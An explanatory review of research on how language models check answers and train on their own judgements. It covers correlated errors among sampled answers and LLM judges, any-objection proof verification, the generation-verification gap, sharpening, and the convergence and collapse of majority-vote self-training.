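In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) counted the most persistent of the errors that a vote can't remove. They asked models questions from the trivia test TriviaQA and the science test SciQ, and took each model's answer with randomness turned off. If it was wrong, they drew 15 more samples. They call the error "self-consistent" if all 15 had the same meaning as the first answer, and "inconsistent" otherwise.

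The models were nine versions of Qwen and Llama, with 1 billion to 72 billion parameters. Inconsistent errors fell markedly as the models got larger, while self-consistent errors stayed about as frequent or rose slightly. As a result, a growing share of the remaining errors were ones on which samples agreed. If this pattern holds elsewhere, checking whether samples agree will become a less useful way to detect errors as models improve.

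Tan and colleagues then tried to detect the errors without looking up the answers. They scored each detector by the probability that it rates a randomly chosen wrong answer as more suspicious than a randomly chosen right one, so 0.5 is chance. A detector that measures disagreement among samples scored between 0.82 and 0.92 on inconsistent errors but only between 0.36 and 0.54 on self-consistent ones, because there is no disagreement to measure when every sample makes the same error. Asking the model whether its own answer was true worked somewhat better on self-consistent errors, scoring between 0.53 and 0.75, but it also did worse on them than on inconsistent errors.

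Using another model to check answers helped more. The larger Llama3.1-70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen2.5-14B made a self-consistent error. Tan and colleagues trained a detector on the internal activity of the model that gave the answer. Adding the activity of a different model as it processed that answer improved detection of self-consistent errors in every test.

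The definition is strict, so it undercounts the errors that a majority vote would fail to correct. If a model gives the same wrong answer 95% of the time, all 15 samples will repeat it only 46% of the time (0.95¹⁵). More than half of such errors would therefore count as inconsistent, although a vote would almost never correct them. It is also unclear how far the trend extends to proofs. These questions mostly test recall, where a model may have learned a false fact, whereas a long derivation has many steps at which samples can diverge. All the models are also from 2024 or earlier.

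### Votes across different models

If different models make different errors, a panel of them should come closer to Condorcet's ideal. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested this with nine models from seven families, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3. On the main test, the models judged whether the first sentence in each of 1,000 pairs implies the second, contradicts it or does neither. A hundred people had labelled each pair, and Kohli treated the majority label as correct.

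To express how much the judges' errors overlap, he used a formula from survey sampling. Write 1 for each item that a judge gets wrong and 0 for each item it gets right. The correlation between two judges' lists, φ, is 1 if they err on exactly the same items and 0 if one judge's errors are unrelated to the other's. Averaging *k* independent votes divides the variance of a single vote by *k*. If every pair of votes has correlation φ, the variance of the average is larger by a factor of 1 + (*k* − 1)φ. The number of independent votes that would have the same variance is

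effective number of votes = *k* / (1 + (*k* − 1)φ)

The nine judges had an average correlation (φ) of 0.391, so their votes were equivalent to 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391), or 2.18, independent votes. Five judges are equivalent to 1.96. With the same average correlation, no number of judges would be equivalent to more than 1/0.391, or about 2.6, independent votes.

The majority vote of the nine judges was right on 72.0% of the pairs, compared with 71.8% for the best single judge. Kohli estimated that judges with the same individual error rates, voting independently, would have reached about 94%. Even when all nine judges agreed, as they did on 319 pairs, they were wrong on 29 of them (9.1%). With independent voters, unanimous verdicts would have been wrong about once in 5,000 cases.

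More sophisticated ways of combining the votes recovered little of the 22-point shortfall. Kohli tried weighting judges by their accuracy, which closed less than 1% of it. A method that estimates each judge's typical errors from the pattern of votes did worse than a plain majority on the main test. On another dataset, it closed 10.5% of a smaller shortfall, the best result for any stable method. A weighting designed to offset correlated errors closed 20.6% of the shortfall on one dataset but fell below a plain majority on another. Asking the judges to reason step by step raised φ to 0.456 and lowered the majority's accuracy to 69.2%.

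Choosing judges from different companies didn't solve the problem either. Models from the same family were on average only slightly more correlated than models from different families. The three most similar pairs each combined models from different companies, and Claude and Gemini were the most similar. When Kohli kept only the best judge from each family, the effective number of votes fell to 1.93.

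Some of this overlap may come from the test. Whether one sentence contradicts another depends partly on how strictly one reads, and the models chose "contradiction" too often, so they may all read more strictly than the crowd rather than share a blind spot. But that can't explain all of the overlap. The nine judges were still worth only 2.67 votes on the 179 pairs where at least 80% of people agreed, and 1.99 on RewardBench, where models choose the better of two responses and the right choice is fixed in advance. The best single judge also beat the majority on RewardBench, by 95.5% to 92.7%, although identifying that judge requires knowing the right answers.

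Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava (2026) found in *SLMJURY* that, with smaller models, a majority vote of three judges added only 0.06 percentage points to an accuracy of about 89%. The judges could see a reference answer, so their task was easier than a verifier's.

Kohli's result looks inconsistent with the 9.6% that Tan and colleagues found because the two figures measure different things. Tan and colleagues counted cases in which another model gives the same wrong answer every time, to questions with many possible wrong answers. Kohli's judges had only two or three options, so judges that were wrong on the same item often chose the same wrong label. A verifier's verdict on a proof is more like Kohli's task, but a verifier also has to name a fault, so two models can disagree in more ways.

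Li and Hai worked out how much error remains in an unlimited panel. In their model, each judge's assessment is the sum of a component that all judges share and a component of its own. A larger panel averages out the individual components but leaves the shared one as it was. If each judge is right with probability *p* above one half, and the correlation between their underlying assessments is ρ, the majority's error rate approaches

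Φ(−Φ⁻¹(*p*) / √ρ)

where Φ(*z*) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below *z*. For judges who are right 80% of the time, with a ρ of 0.6, this gives about 14%. An endless panel would therefore still make more than two thirds of a single judge's errors. Between freely downloadable models from different families, Li and Hai measured average correlations of 0.58 on good items and 0.60 on bad ones. The range was wide, though. At the low end of it, only 21% of the single judge's error would remain, and at the high end 90%.

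Li and Hai also asked whether a simple majority is the right rule. Majority and unanimity are both cases of a general rule that accepts an item only if at least *k* of the *n* judges approve it. The best *k* depends on how common bad items are and how much worse it is to accept a bad one than to reject a good one. They estimated the judges' error rates and correlations on half the items and used them to choose *k* for the other half. This reduced the average loss by 15.7% compared with always using a majority. About four fifths of the improvement came from accounting for how bad each kind of error is, and the rest from allowing for correlated errors.

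### One objection in ten readings

The choice of rule matters even more for proofs, because one real gap makes a proof invalid however many readers overlook it. Suppose a verifier finds a subtle gap in only one reading out of ten. Since each reading is right less than half the time, Condorcet's theorem implies that majority voting makes the verifier less likely to catch the gap. Its chance falls from 10% with a single reading to almost zero with a majority vote over 64 readings.

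If the rule is to reject the proof when any reading objects, the chance of catching the gap after *n* readings is

1 − (1 − *q*)ⁿ

where *q* is the chance that one reading objects. For *q* = 0.1 and 64 readings, this is 99.9%.

| Chance that one reading objects | A majority of 64 objects | At least one of 64 objects |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 93% | Almost 100% |
| 10% | Almost 0% | 99.9% |
| 2% | Almost 0% | 73% |
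| 1% | Almost 0% | 47% |
| 0% | 0% | 0% |

Repeated readings accumulate false objections as well as correct ones. If a verifier raises a false objection in 2% of its readings of a sound proof, 64 readings will produce at least one false objection to about 73% of sound proofs. If one objection is enough to label a proof wrong, a generator trained on those labels would lose its reward for most of its valid proofs.

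Requiring more than one objection helps somewhat. In this example, requiring two objections flags 37% of sound proofs and still catches 99.0% of those with the gap. Requiring three objections flags 14% and catches 96%. But if only 2% of readings find a real gap, no threshold can separate that proof from a sound one that attracts false objections equally often, so someone has to look at what the objections claim.

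DeepSeek's labelling rule does this by having the model assess each objection several times. Suppose it makes five assessments per objection and takes the majority verdict, and each assessment is right 90% of the time. It then upholds a false objection about 0.9% of the time and a real one about 99% of the time. With 64 readings and the rates above, the share of sound proofs flagged falls from 73% to about 1%, while the rule still catches 99.9% of the proofs with the gap.

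These figures assume that the model errs by chance when it assesses a false objection. If one false objection in ten is so plausible that the model confirms it every time, the rule flags about 12% of sound proofs, even if it rejects all the other false objections. The confirmation step is also a majority vote by one model, so a consistent error can defeat it too.

Confirmation also can't help with a flaw that the verifier never finds, however many times it reads the proof. If the verifier reports no flaw in 64 readings, we can conclude with 95% confidence only that it reports one in fewer than about 5% of its readings of this proof. The proof may be sound, or it may have a flaw that the verifier can't recognize.

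A complete absence of objections can even be a bad sign. Li and Hai show that if judges' errors are more strongly correlated on bad items than on good ones, unanimous approval can be weaker evidence than a large majority. In an invented example, half the proofs are sound and half are flawed, and a verifier raises false objections in 10% of its readings of sound proofs. It never objects to one in 20 of the flawed proofs, and it catches the flaw in each of the others in half of its readings. A sound proof gets through 64 readings without an objection only about once in 850 times, so a proof with no objections is almost certainly flawed, while one with six is almost certainly sound. This reversal happens only if false objections are fairly common. If the verifier raised them in 2% of its readings of sound proofs, a proof with no objections would be sound about 85% of the time.

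### Pessimistic verification

*Pessimistic Verification for Open-Ended Math Questions* (Huang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) tested the any-objection rule on real proofs. In the simplest version, a model reads the whole proof several times, and the system rejects the proof if the model reports an error on any reading. In the "vertical" version, the proof is divided into short blocks, and the model examines each block closely, once. In the "progressive" version, the model checks the whole proof, then each half, then each quarter, stopping after any round in which it reports an error. Three rounds take at most 1 + 2 + 4 = 7 checks, and careless proofs usually fail early, which saves computing.

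On 300 human-graded solutions to olympiad-level problems, adding more readings barely changed the accuracy of a majority vote but steadily improved the accuracy of the any-objection rule. This would be expected if most of the remaining flaws are caught in fewer than half of the readings.

The improved method rejected more flawed proofs but also more valid ones. On the full set of 1,000 solutions, a single reading by OpenAI's GPT-5-mini accepted 91.7% of the valid proofs and rejected about 66% of the flawed ones (calculated from the paper's combined score). With the seven-check progressive version, it accepted 85.0% of the valid proofs and rejected 81.6% of the flawed ones. If half of all proofs are valid, the share of accepted proofs that are valid rises from about 73% to 82%. Across the models tested, strong and weak verifiers accepted valid proofs at nearly the same rate and differed mainly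 in how often they rejected flawed ones.

Were the rejected "valid" proofs really valid? Huang and colleagues read a sample of them for four models:

| Verifier | Found a critical error that the graders had missed | Objected to a minor error | Objected without good reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 8 | 0 | 2 |
| GPT-5 | 9 | 9 | 2 |
| GPT-5-mini | 10 | 6 | 4 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 1 | 1 | 18 |

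For the three stronger models, most of the objections were at least partly right, and many revealed mistakes by the human graders. These cases support the researchers' conclusion that the test underestimates strong verifiers. However, the researchers were judging their own method, and they looked mainly at proofs that the graders had labelled valid and the verifier had rejected. The graders may also have missed errors in proofs that the verifier accepted, and correcting those labels would lower the verifier's score.

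For Qwen3-30B-A3B, 18 of 20 objections were baseless. The researchers justify acting on any objection by arguing that models usually give sound reasons before they report an error, so false objections are rare. That seems fair for the stronger models but not for Qwen3-30B-A3B. A developer with a weaker verifier would need to confirm its objections before using them as labels.

The results for GPT-5-mini also give a rough idea of how often errors repeat. If each check had a 66% chance of catching each flaw, independently of the other checks, seven checks would have missed about one flawed proof in 2,000. They missed 18%. If false objections had also been independent, the system would have rejected 45% of the valid proofs, but it rejected 15%. The comparison is loose because checking a quarter of a proof isn't the same as reading the whole. The benchmark also counts any solution short of full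 marks as flawed, so some of the misses may be trivial slips. Even so, the number of missed flaws is far too high to be explained by independent errors, which means the checks repeatedly went wrong on the same proofs.

Huang and colleagues also used the method to guide a search for proofs, in which Gemini 3 Pro Preview wrote a solution, checked it and revised it until it passed. On the six problems of IMO 2025, a direct attempt scored 13 out of 42 points. The search scored 17 when each check used 12 full readings, and 22 when it used the progressive version, which also took about a quarter fewer tokens. The five-point difference comes from two problems in a single run that the researchers graded themselves, so it is weak evidence that the progressive version is better. Both versions of the search lowered the score on one problem from 6 to 4, and two other problems stayed at zero.

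## The gap between producing an answer and checking it

A vote shows what a model already tends to say. Training the model on its own judgements can still improve it, because judging an answer is often easier than finding one. For example, it takes a while to find two whole numbers greater than 1 whose product is 8,633, but only a moment to check that 89 × 97 works. A model that checks answers better than it produces them can sample many answers and train on those that pass its own check.

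### Measuring the gap

Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, measure this generation-verification gap by how much filtering raises accuracy. Let *J*(*f*) be the probability that a response sampled from generator *f* is right, averaged over problems. A verifier *g* scores each response, and a function *w* turns the score into a weight, for example 1 for "keep" and 0 for "discard". On problem *x*, the filtered generator *f*[*g*] gives response *y* with a probability proportional to

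*f*(*y* | *x*) × *w*(score that *g* gives to *y*)

and the gap is

gap(*f*, *g*) = *J*(*f*[*g*]) − *J*(*f*)

Suppose a generator is right 30% of the time on every problem, and the verifier has a true-positive rate (TPR) of 80% and a true-negative rate (TNR) of 70%. Of 1,000 responses, 300 are right and 700 wrong. The verifier accepts 240 of the right ones and 210 of the wrong ones, so 240 out of 450, or 53%, of the accepted responses are right. The gap is 23 percentage points. In general, if the generator is right with probability *p*,

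accuracy after filtering = *p* × TPR / (*p* × TPR + (1 − *p*) × (1 − TNR))

| True-positive rate | True-negative rate | Accuracy after filtering | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 70% | 53% | +23 points |
| 50% | 95% | 81% | +51 points |
| 95% | 30% | 37% | +7 points |
| 60% | 40% | 30% | 0 |
| 50% | 40% | 26% | −4 points |

The gap is positive whenever the verifier is more likely to accept a right answer than a wrong one. When the generator is usually wrong, a strict verifier helps most, even if it rejects half of the right answers.

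The example assumes that the generator is right 30% of the time on each problem. If it always solved 30% of the problems and always failed the rest, the gap would be zero with any verifier, because filtering only changes the mix of responses to the same problem. So for the gap to be above zero, the generator has to sometimes solve problems that it often fails. Training also has to reproduce the filtered mix, or the new model will gain less than the gap.

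Song and colleagues also define a relative gap, which divides the gain on each problem by the largest gain possible. In the example it is 23/70, or 33%. This makes strong and weak generators easier to compare, since a model that is already right 99% of the time can gain at most one percentage point.

### Tasks with and without a gap

The experiments used base models (models not trained to follow instructions) from the Qwen, Llama and Yi families. Each model wrote 128 responses per problem and judged each response once. In one method, the score was the probability that the model would call the response "Correct" rather than "Incorrect". In others, the model wrote a short justification before giving a verdict or a score out of 10.

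The gaps on grade-school mathematics were mostly a few points. Qwen-1.5-7B was right 53.2% of the time and gained 4.1 points from written verdicts and 7.4 from one-word verdicts. The next larger Qwen-1.5 model gained 1.8 points from written verdicts but lost 5.6 from one-word verdicts. The gap therefore depends on both the model and how it checks answers.

The relative gap tended to grow with the computing power used to train the model. When the models scored answers out of 10, the gap was 0.4% for the 7-billion-parameter version of Llama-2 and 12.2% for the 70-billion version. Song and colleagues conclude that small models can't improve themselves, but the smallest Qwen-2 model, with half a billion parameters, gained 3.4 points from one-word verdicts and almost nothing from written ones.

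In experiments that paired generators with different verifiers, a stronger verifier widened the gap and a stronger generator narrowed it, because a better generator's mistakes are harder to spot. This is a problem for any cycle in which the generator improves faster than the verifier.

Most models gained nothing on 288 small sudoku puzzles (four rows by four columns), even though checking a completed grid is far easier than filling one in. Qwen-2-72B gained the most, rising from 8.8% to 25.8%, while the 7-billion-parameter version stayed at about 2%. Song and colleagues suggest that most models' training data included examples of checking mathematical solutions but not sudoku grids, so the models may have been unable to carry out even this easy check.

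On Natural Questions, a test of factual knowledge, no model gained as much as one point from filtering. Qwen-2-72B answered 41.5% correctly and gained at most 0.3 points. A proposed explanation is that a model needs the same fact to check an answer as to give it. However, this test used only one-word verdicts, which were the less reliable checking method in mathematics.

### Recognizing a fact before recalling it

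Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026), in *The Future of Facts*, found that a gap exists for facts but appears and disappears with training. They distinguish it from the computational gap, where checking a solution takes less work than finding it, and from the aesthetic gap, where a reader can recognize great prose without being able to write it.

They invented 150 facts, such as a cure for a fictional disease, so that no model could have seen them before. They then trained eight open models on paraphrases of each fact and tested the models during training. The models learned to recognize the right answer before they could produce it. The gap closed for most models with enough repetition. It reopened when training moved to unrelated facts, because the models forgot how to produce the answers faster than they forgot how to recognize them.

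The same pattern appeared in OpenAI's GPT 5.4 and Google's Gemini 3, which the researchers asked about stock prices, basketball scores and lottery numbers from 2002 to 2024. The gap appeared for moderately well-known facts, as the models could neither produce nor check the most obscure ones and could do both for the best-known. For basketball games from around 2013, GPT 5.4 gave the right score 50% of the time, accepted the right score 80% of the time and rejected a wrong one 88% of the time. By the formula above, checking answers at those rates would raise its accuracy from 50% to 87%.

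That figure is probably too optimistic for self-training, because the researchers supplied the wrong scores. In Song and colleagues' test, the model had to reject its own mistakes. A model that has wrongly learned that Sydney is the capital of Australia will write "Sydney" and then accept it, though it might easily reject "Perth". This could explain much of the difference between the two studies, but they also used different models and questions. Davidson and colleagues didn't test whether training on a model's own verdicts improves its recall.

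Another of their results suggests that a vote on verdicts can approve two incompatible answers, whereas a vote on answers has to choose one. When they replaced the answer to an invented fact and trained the models on the new version, the models gave the new answer but still accepted the old one. GPT 5.4 and Gemini 3 showed a milder version of this with the American music charts, where they were better at rejecting a random song from the top ten than one that had held the chart position a week earlier or later.

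### What sharpening can concentrate

Even where a gap exists, training on self-judged answers adds no outside information. *Self-Improvement in Language Models* (Huang, Block and colleagues, 2024) argues that it can still help by making it easier to reach knowledge that the model rarely expresses, which the paper calls "sharpening". The model assigns each response a self-reward, a score computed without outside feedback, and training makes the highest-scoring responses more likely.

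Their theory uses the simplest self-reward, the probability the model gives the whole response. Suppose a model starts a solution with method A 60% of the time and method B 40% of the time. After A it splits evenly between three endings, so each complete solution has a probability of 20%. After B it continues the same way 90% of the time, so that solution has a probability of 36%. Greedy decoding, which picks the most likely next token at every step, starts with A and misses the most likely solution. Sampling produces it only about one time in three. Sharpening can raise its probability above 50%, at which point sampling usually produces it and greedy decoding always does.

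With reinforcement learning, the ideal result of this training is

new probability of *y* ∝ (old probability of *y*)^(1 + 1/β)

where β sets how strongly training holds the model to its starting point. With β = 1, training squares the old probabilities and rescales them, which raises the 36% solution to about 52%. With β = 0.25 it reaches 86%. The order of the responses never changes, and a response with a probability of zero stays at zero.

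Huang and colleagues treat majority voting as another self-reward, in which a response's score is the total probability of all responses with the same final answer. If $96 is the model's most common answer to the restaurant problem, sharpening makes that answer even more common. Sharpening therefore improves a model only if the responses it favours are right, which the theory doesn't guarantee.

The theory does show how much sampling the process needs. The cost depends on a "coverage coefficient",

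*C* = average over problems of 1 / (probability of the model's most likely response)

If that response has a probability of 1 in 1,000 on every problem, *C* is 1,000, and it takes about 1,000 samples on average to see it once. Huang and colleagues prove that, in the worst case, any method that only samples responses and checks their probabilities needs more samples as *C* grows. Reinforcement learning that deliberately explores unusual responses can avoid this dependence on *C*, but only if the family of models has a suitable mathematical structure.

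In the experiments, the most probable of 50 responses was right more often than a single random sample for every combination of model and task, but it beat greedy decoding for only some of them. Drawing more samples sometimes lowered accuracy, because the model's probabilities were a poor guide to correctness or because they favoured short responses that skipped the reasoning. Majority voting was generally more accurate than choosing the most probable response.

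Training on the selected responses also improved accuracy. Microsoft's Phi-3.5-Mini became about 19% more accurate on MATH, a set of competition problems, than it had been with greedy decoding before training, but only 2% more accurate on grade-school problems. These results are somewhat optimistic because the researchers chose combinations that had looked promising and reported the best checkpoint from each run.

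Almost every model also gave the right answer to most problems at least once in 50 attempts, which suggests that a better self-reward could improve them further. But several of the tasks were multiple-choice or true-or-false, where 50 attempts will often include the right answer by luck. A model is unlikely to write a valid proof by luck, and if it never writes one for a theorem, reweighting its attempts won't produce one. Practice on easier theorems might still help it with harder ones. Song and colleagues allow for this possibility but saw no sign of it in their experiments.

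### Why the gains run out

Suppose the verifier in the worked example kept accepting 80% of right answers and rejecting 70% of wrong ones, with independent random mistakes in each round. Each round of filtering would then multiply the odds of a right answer by 0.8/0.3, or about 2.7, and the generator would eventually become almost perfect. If the verifier instead gives the same verdict on the same answer every time, the first round removes all the wrong answers it can detect.

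| Rounds of filtering and training | Accuracy if verdicts vary at random | Accuracy if verdicts never change |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30% | 30% |
| 1 | 53% | 53% |
| 2 | 75% | 53% |
| 3 | 89% | 53% |
| 4 | 96% | 53% |

In the last column, the generator has learned to write only answers that the verifier accepts. The verifier's true-positive rate on those answers is 100% and its true-negative rate is 0%, so the gap is zero even though almost half of the answers are wrong.

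Real models seem closer to the last column. Song and colleagues collected 64 verdicts per response, and on most responses the larger Qwen-1.5 models gave nearly the same verdict every time. In repeated training on grade-school problems, the gap fell almost to zero within two or three rounds, at a similar speed for models with 7 billion to 72 billion parameters. With one-word verdicts, it was almost gone after one round.

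Training also made the models more likely to find a right answer in a few attempts at a problem, but less likely to find one in a large number of attempts. They had probably stopped producing some rare right answers that they couldn't recognize. The 7-billion-parameter model showed no such decline over many attempts when the researchers used an answer key as its verifier. The decline returned when they used the 72-billion-parameter model, which is stronger but still makes mistakes. They attribute the decline to wrong answers that the verifier accepts and training then reinforces.

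Rising accuracy can hide that the gap has closed. In the first round, two of the models improved by more than the gap allowed, because training also taught them to put their answers in the required format. A developer who looked only at test scores would have credited this gain to better mathematics.

### A model of the slowdown

Sun, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *Theoretical Modeling of Large Language Model Self-Improvement Training Dynamics Through Solver-Verifier Gap*, describe this slowdown with two equations. "Solver" is their word for the generator. They measure both capabilities by uncertainty, so lower values are better:

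- *U*ₛ is the average negative log-probability of a response that the model samples.
- *U*ᵥ is the same average for the response that the model selects from several samples. It first discards those that it scores poorly, then picks the one with the highest probability after adjusting for length.

The gap is *G* = *U*ₛ − *U*ᵥ. Over training time *t*, both uncertainties fall at rates that depend on the gap:

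d*U*ₛ/d*t* = −α(*kG* − *b*)

d*U*ᵥ/d*t* = −β(*kG* − *b*)

The solver improves faster than the verifier (α is greater than β), so the gap shrinks, and improvement slows as it does. Subtracting the second equation from the first and solving gives

*G*(*t*) = *b*/*k* + (*G*₀ − *b*/*k*) × e^(−*k*(α − β)*t*)

where *G*₀ is the gap at the start. The solver's uncertainty approaches the limit

*U*ₛ(∞) = *U*ₛ(0) − α/(α − β) × (*G*₀ − *b*/*k*)

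In an invented example, a model has a solver uncertainty of 1.0 and a verifier uncertainty of 0.6, with α = 0.4, β = 0.1, *k* = 1 and *b* = 0. The gap starts at 0.4 and halves about every 2.3 epochs (passes through the training problems). Both uncertainties end at about 0.47. If the verifier had started at 0.5, both would have ended at about 0.33, so a better initial verifier leads to a better final solver. If *b* is above zero, improvement stops before the gap closes.

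Sun and colleagues trained Microsoft's Phi-4-mini on its own selected responses for 10 epochs. Its accuracy on the MATH training problems rose from 30.3% to 45.1%. Exponential curves fitted the model's uncertainties on both grade-school problems and MATH with an *R*² above 0.9 (1 would be a perfect fit).

That is good evidence that progress slows in roughly this way, but weaker evidence for the mechanism, because many processes that level off produce curves of this shape. Sun and colleagues call their approach "phenomenological", meaning it describes the behaviour without deriving it from how the network learns. They assume that one function of the gap drives both capabilities and that the solver learns faster. They approximate that function with a straight line, check the approximation against the data, and fit the coefficients. They suggest predicting the limit by fitting the first few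 epochs, but the reported curves are fitted to all 10, so this kind of forecast remains untested there.

The limit also concerns uncertainty, and a model can become more certain without becoming more accurate. In 20 of 24 combinations of model, task and verification method, uncertainty and accuracy were strongly negatively correlated (stronger than −0.8), with accuracy rising as uncertainty fell. For Phi-3.5-mini on MATH, the two were almost unrelated, so a predicted limit on uncertainty is little help in estimating how many problems the model will solve.

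The formula also implies that if two models have equally good verifiers and the same coefficients, the one with the worse solver ends up better, because it starts with a larger gap. This is hard to believe, and it suggests that coefficients fitted to one model shouldn't be used to forecast another. Sun and colleagues' own results also suggest this. Among three versions of a 1-billion-parameter model, the fitted α was 146 for the version with the least previous training and 16 for the one that had already been through reinforcement learning.

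### What would reopen the gap

To restart progress, a retrained verifier has to separate right from wrong among the answers that the old one accepted. In the worked example, 53% of these answers are right. If the new verifier accepts 95% of the right ones and only 60% of the wrong ones, filtering raises accuracy to 64%. If it only learns to reject mistakes that the generator no longer makes, accuracy stays at 53%, however much the verifier improves on an older test.

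The new labels must therefore differ from the old verifier's verdicts, because the old verifier has already approved every mistake that remains. Such labels can come from experts or, to some extent, from a different way of checking. Song and colleagues found that Qwen-2-72B gained at most 2.5 points on grade-school problems from any one of three checking methods, but 3.7 points when a response had to pass all three.

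Another model can help if it is good enough. Sun and colleagues replaced some of the self-selected training responses with responses from DeepSeek-V3, a much larger model. On MATH, this raised the final accuracy of Phi-4-mini by about 1 point and of Llama-3.2-3B by about 3, compared with self-training alone. On grade-school problems, where self-training had already brought both models to almost 89%, the replacements made no difference to Phi-4-mini and slightly lowered Llama's accuracy. Whether the outside responses came early or late mattered little. Since these responses were complete solutions, they could also have taught the models new methods, so the gains weren't necessarily due to better checking.

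DeepSeekMath-V2's automated labels rely mainly on extra computation, since many readings can catch a fault that a single reading would probably miss. Training on these labels can teach the next verifier to notice the fault in one reading. This is sharpening applied to the verifier, so it can't teach the verifier to find a fault that every reading misses.

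## What training on the majority answer converges to

The simplest self-training cycle has no separate verifier. The model attempts a problem several times, the majority answer becomes the pseudo-label, and training rewards every attempt that reached it. The updated model then votes on the next batch of problems, so each vote influences later ones.

In 2025 Zuo and colleagues introduced a version called test-time reinforcement learning (TTRL), in which a model trains on the same problems it will be tested on, without seeing the answers. Solutions that reach the majority answer get a reward of 1, and all others get 0. TTRL is the main example in work by He, Zuo and colleagues.

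The reported gains are large. Before training, the majority answer from 1,024 attempts by Qwen2.5-Math-7B was right on 50.8% of the 30 problems in AIME 2024. After training for 100 passes through those problems, the model's single attempts were right 68.1% of the time. For the 1.5-billion-parameter version, the majority answer was right on 37.3% before training, and single attempts were right 48.9% of the time afterward.

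A vote that large almost always picks the modal answer. If TTRL had only made each problem's modal answer more common, accuracy could not have risen above that of the vote. The larger model's accuracy rose above the vote's by the equivalent of about five problems out of 30, so the modal answer must have changed from wrong to right on at least that many. This can happen because training on one problem also changes the model's answers to others. Still, 30 problems is a small test, and both models come from the same family.

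### How one step changes the odds

To see what the vote does to a single problem, He and colleagues start from the usual goal of this kind of training, which is to earn a high reward without moving too far from the current model:

maximize: average reward − β × KL(new model ‖ current model)

KL, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, measures how far the new model's probabilities have moved, and β sets the penalty for moving. The best new model has a known form:

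new probability of *y* = current probability of *y* × e^(*r*(*y*)/β) / *Z*

Here *r*(*y*) is the reward for solution *y*, and *Z* rescales the probabilities so that they add up to 1. With a vote, the reward is either 1 or 0. Solutions that reach the majority answer are therefore multiplied by e^(1/β), and all others by 1. If *p* is the majority answer's share of the model's attempts, its new share is

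*p*′ = *p* × e^(1/β) / (*p* × e^(1/β) + 1 − *p*)

Dividing *p*′ by 1 − *p*′ gives a simpler rule for the odds:

*p*′ / (1 − *p*′) = e^(1/β) × *p* / (1 − *p*)

Each full step multiplies the odds of the majority answer by the same number, about 2.7 if β = 1. Suppose the model gives one answer to the restaurant bill problem in 40% of attempts and another in 35%, with the rest scattered:

| Full steps | Majority answer | Runner-up | Other answers |
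|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40% | 35% | 25% |
| 1 | 64% | 21% | 15% |
| 2 | 83% | 10% | 7% |
| 3 | 93% | 4% | 3% |

If the majority answer is $108, the correct total, accuracy rises from 40% to 93% in three steps. If the majority answer is $96 and $108 comes second, accuracy falls from 35% to 4%. The formula is the same in both cases because it doesn't include the correct answer.

Solutions that reach the same answer also keep their relative frequencies. If one in ten of the solutions that reach $108 gets there through two mistakes that cancel out, one in ten still does after any number of steps. In this idealized picture, training on the majority answer can make a right answer more common without improving the reasoning behind it.

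In practice, the model makes only one update per vote, which moves it part of a full step in the same direction. GRPO penalizes an answer most when it is the only one that differs from the majority. If seven of eight attempts give $96 and one gives $108, each $96 gets an advantage of about +0.38 and the $108 gets about −2.65.

### The convergence theorem

He and colleagues prove that repeated training on one problem drives the majority answer's share towards 1. Their theorem has two assumptions:

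- **Majority stability:** the answer that wins the first vote also wins every later vote.
- **Effective learning:** the majority answer's share increases at every step.

The remaining share, 1 − *p*, then shrinks geometrically. If every step is full, each one eventually multiplies this share by e^(−1/β), or about 0.37 for β = 1. In the limit, the model always gives the answer that won the first vote.

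Effective learning, as stated, doesn't quite guarantee that the majority answer's share approaches 100%. The share could go from 40% to 50%, 55% and 57.5%, rising forever without passing 60%. The proof in the paper's appendix relies on the stronger condition that every update covers at least some fixed fraction of a full step. If that fraction is a tenth and β = 1, then once the majority answer's share is close to 100%, it takes about 35 updates to reduce the other answers' combined share to a tenth of its size.

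The theorem also penalizes each step's distance from the current model, so the multiplications compound. Many developers instead penalize distance from the original model. If the majority answer stays the same, the best model under that penalty multiplies the answer's original odds only once, and with β = 1 its share would stop at 64%. But developers use much smaller values of β. He et al. used no penalty in their default runs and also tried β = 0.005, which makes the multiplier e^200, so even one multiplication leaves almost nothing for the other answers.

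Majority stability is the more doubtful assumption. It requires many attempts per vote, and He and colleagues used only eight in most of their experiments. When two answers have shares of 40% and 35%, a vote over eight attempts picks the runner-up more than 40% of the time. A few such votes in a row could put the runner-up in the lead, and training would then reinforce that answer.

The assumption can also fail because the same parameters produce the answers to every problem. The theorem applies to one problem in isolation, whereas training alternates between thousands, and an update on one problem can change the majority answer on another. Such changes can improve accuracy, as TTRL's gains on AIME show, but they can also reduce it.

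### Locking in an answer to one problem

The theorem describes training on a single problem well. He and colleagues trained a model separately on each of four problems, using 1,024 attempts per vote to make the majority reliable. At the first step, the majority answer to each problem received only 7% to 15% of the votes. Its share rose to between 80% and 91% by step 20 and to at least 98.5% by step 50, and the majority answer never changed.

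In a related experiment, they trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base in 25 runs, each on a single problem from the MATH-500 test for 100 passes. They checked the model's answer with randomness turned off. In 22 runs, training only strengthened the model's first preference, whether right or wrong. Of the other three, two went from wrong to right and one from right to wrong. The result depended mostly on whether the attempt with the highest reward was usually correct.

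These 25 runs used the average log-probability of the words in a solution as the reward, rather than votes. This favours solutions to which the model already assigns high probability. The runs therefore support the general idea of sharpening, but they can't show how often a vote would have changed the answer.

Once all attempts at a problem agree, GRPO gets no further training signal from it. If they agree on the wrong answer of $96, further voting can't correct it. But the error may not affect other problems, and a model that comes to give its majority answer every time can still be more accurate than before. Suppose half of its attempts are right at first, and its majority answer is right on 60% of problems. If no majority answer changes during training, its accuracy rises to 60% and stays there.

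### Early gains, then collapse

On large training sets, accuracy doesn't settle at the level of the first majority vote. He et al. trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base on about 17,000 competition problems from the DAPO set and tested it on three other sets of problems. At first, training on majority votes worked at least as well as training on the true answers. Later, the model's attempts kept agreeing more with each other while its accuracy fell.

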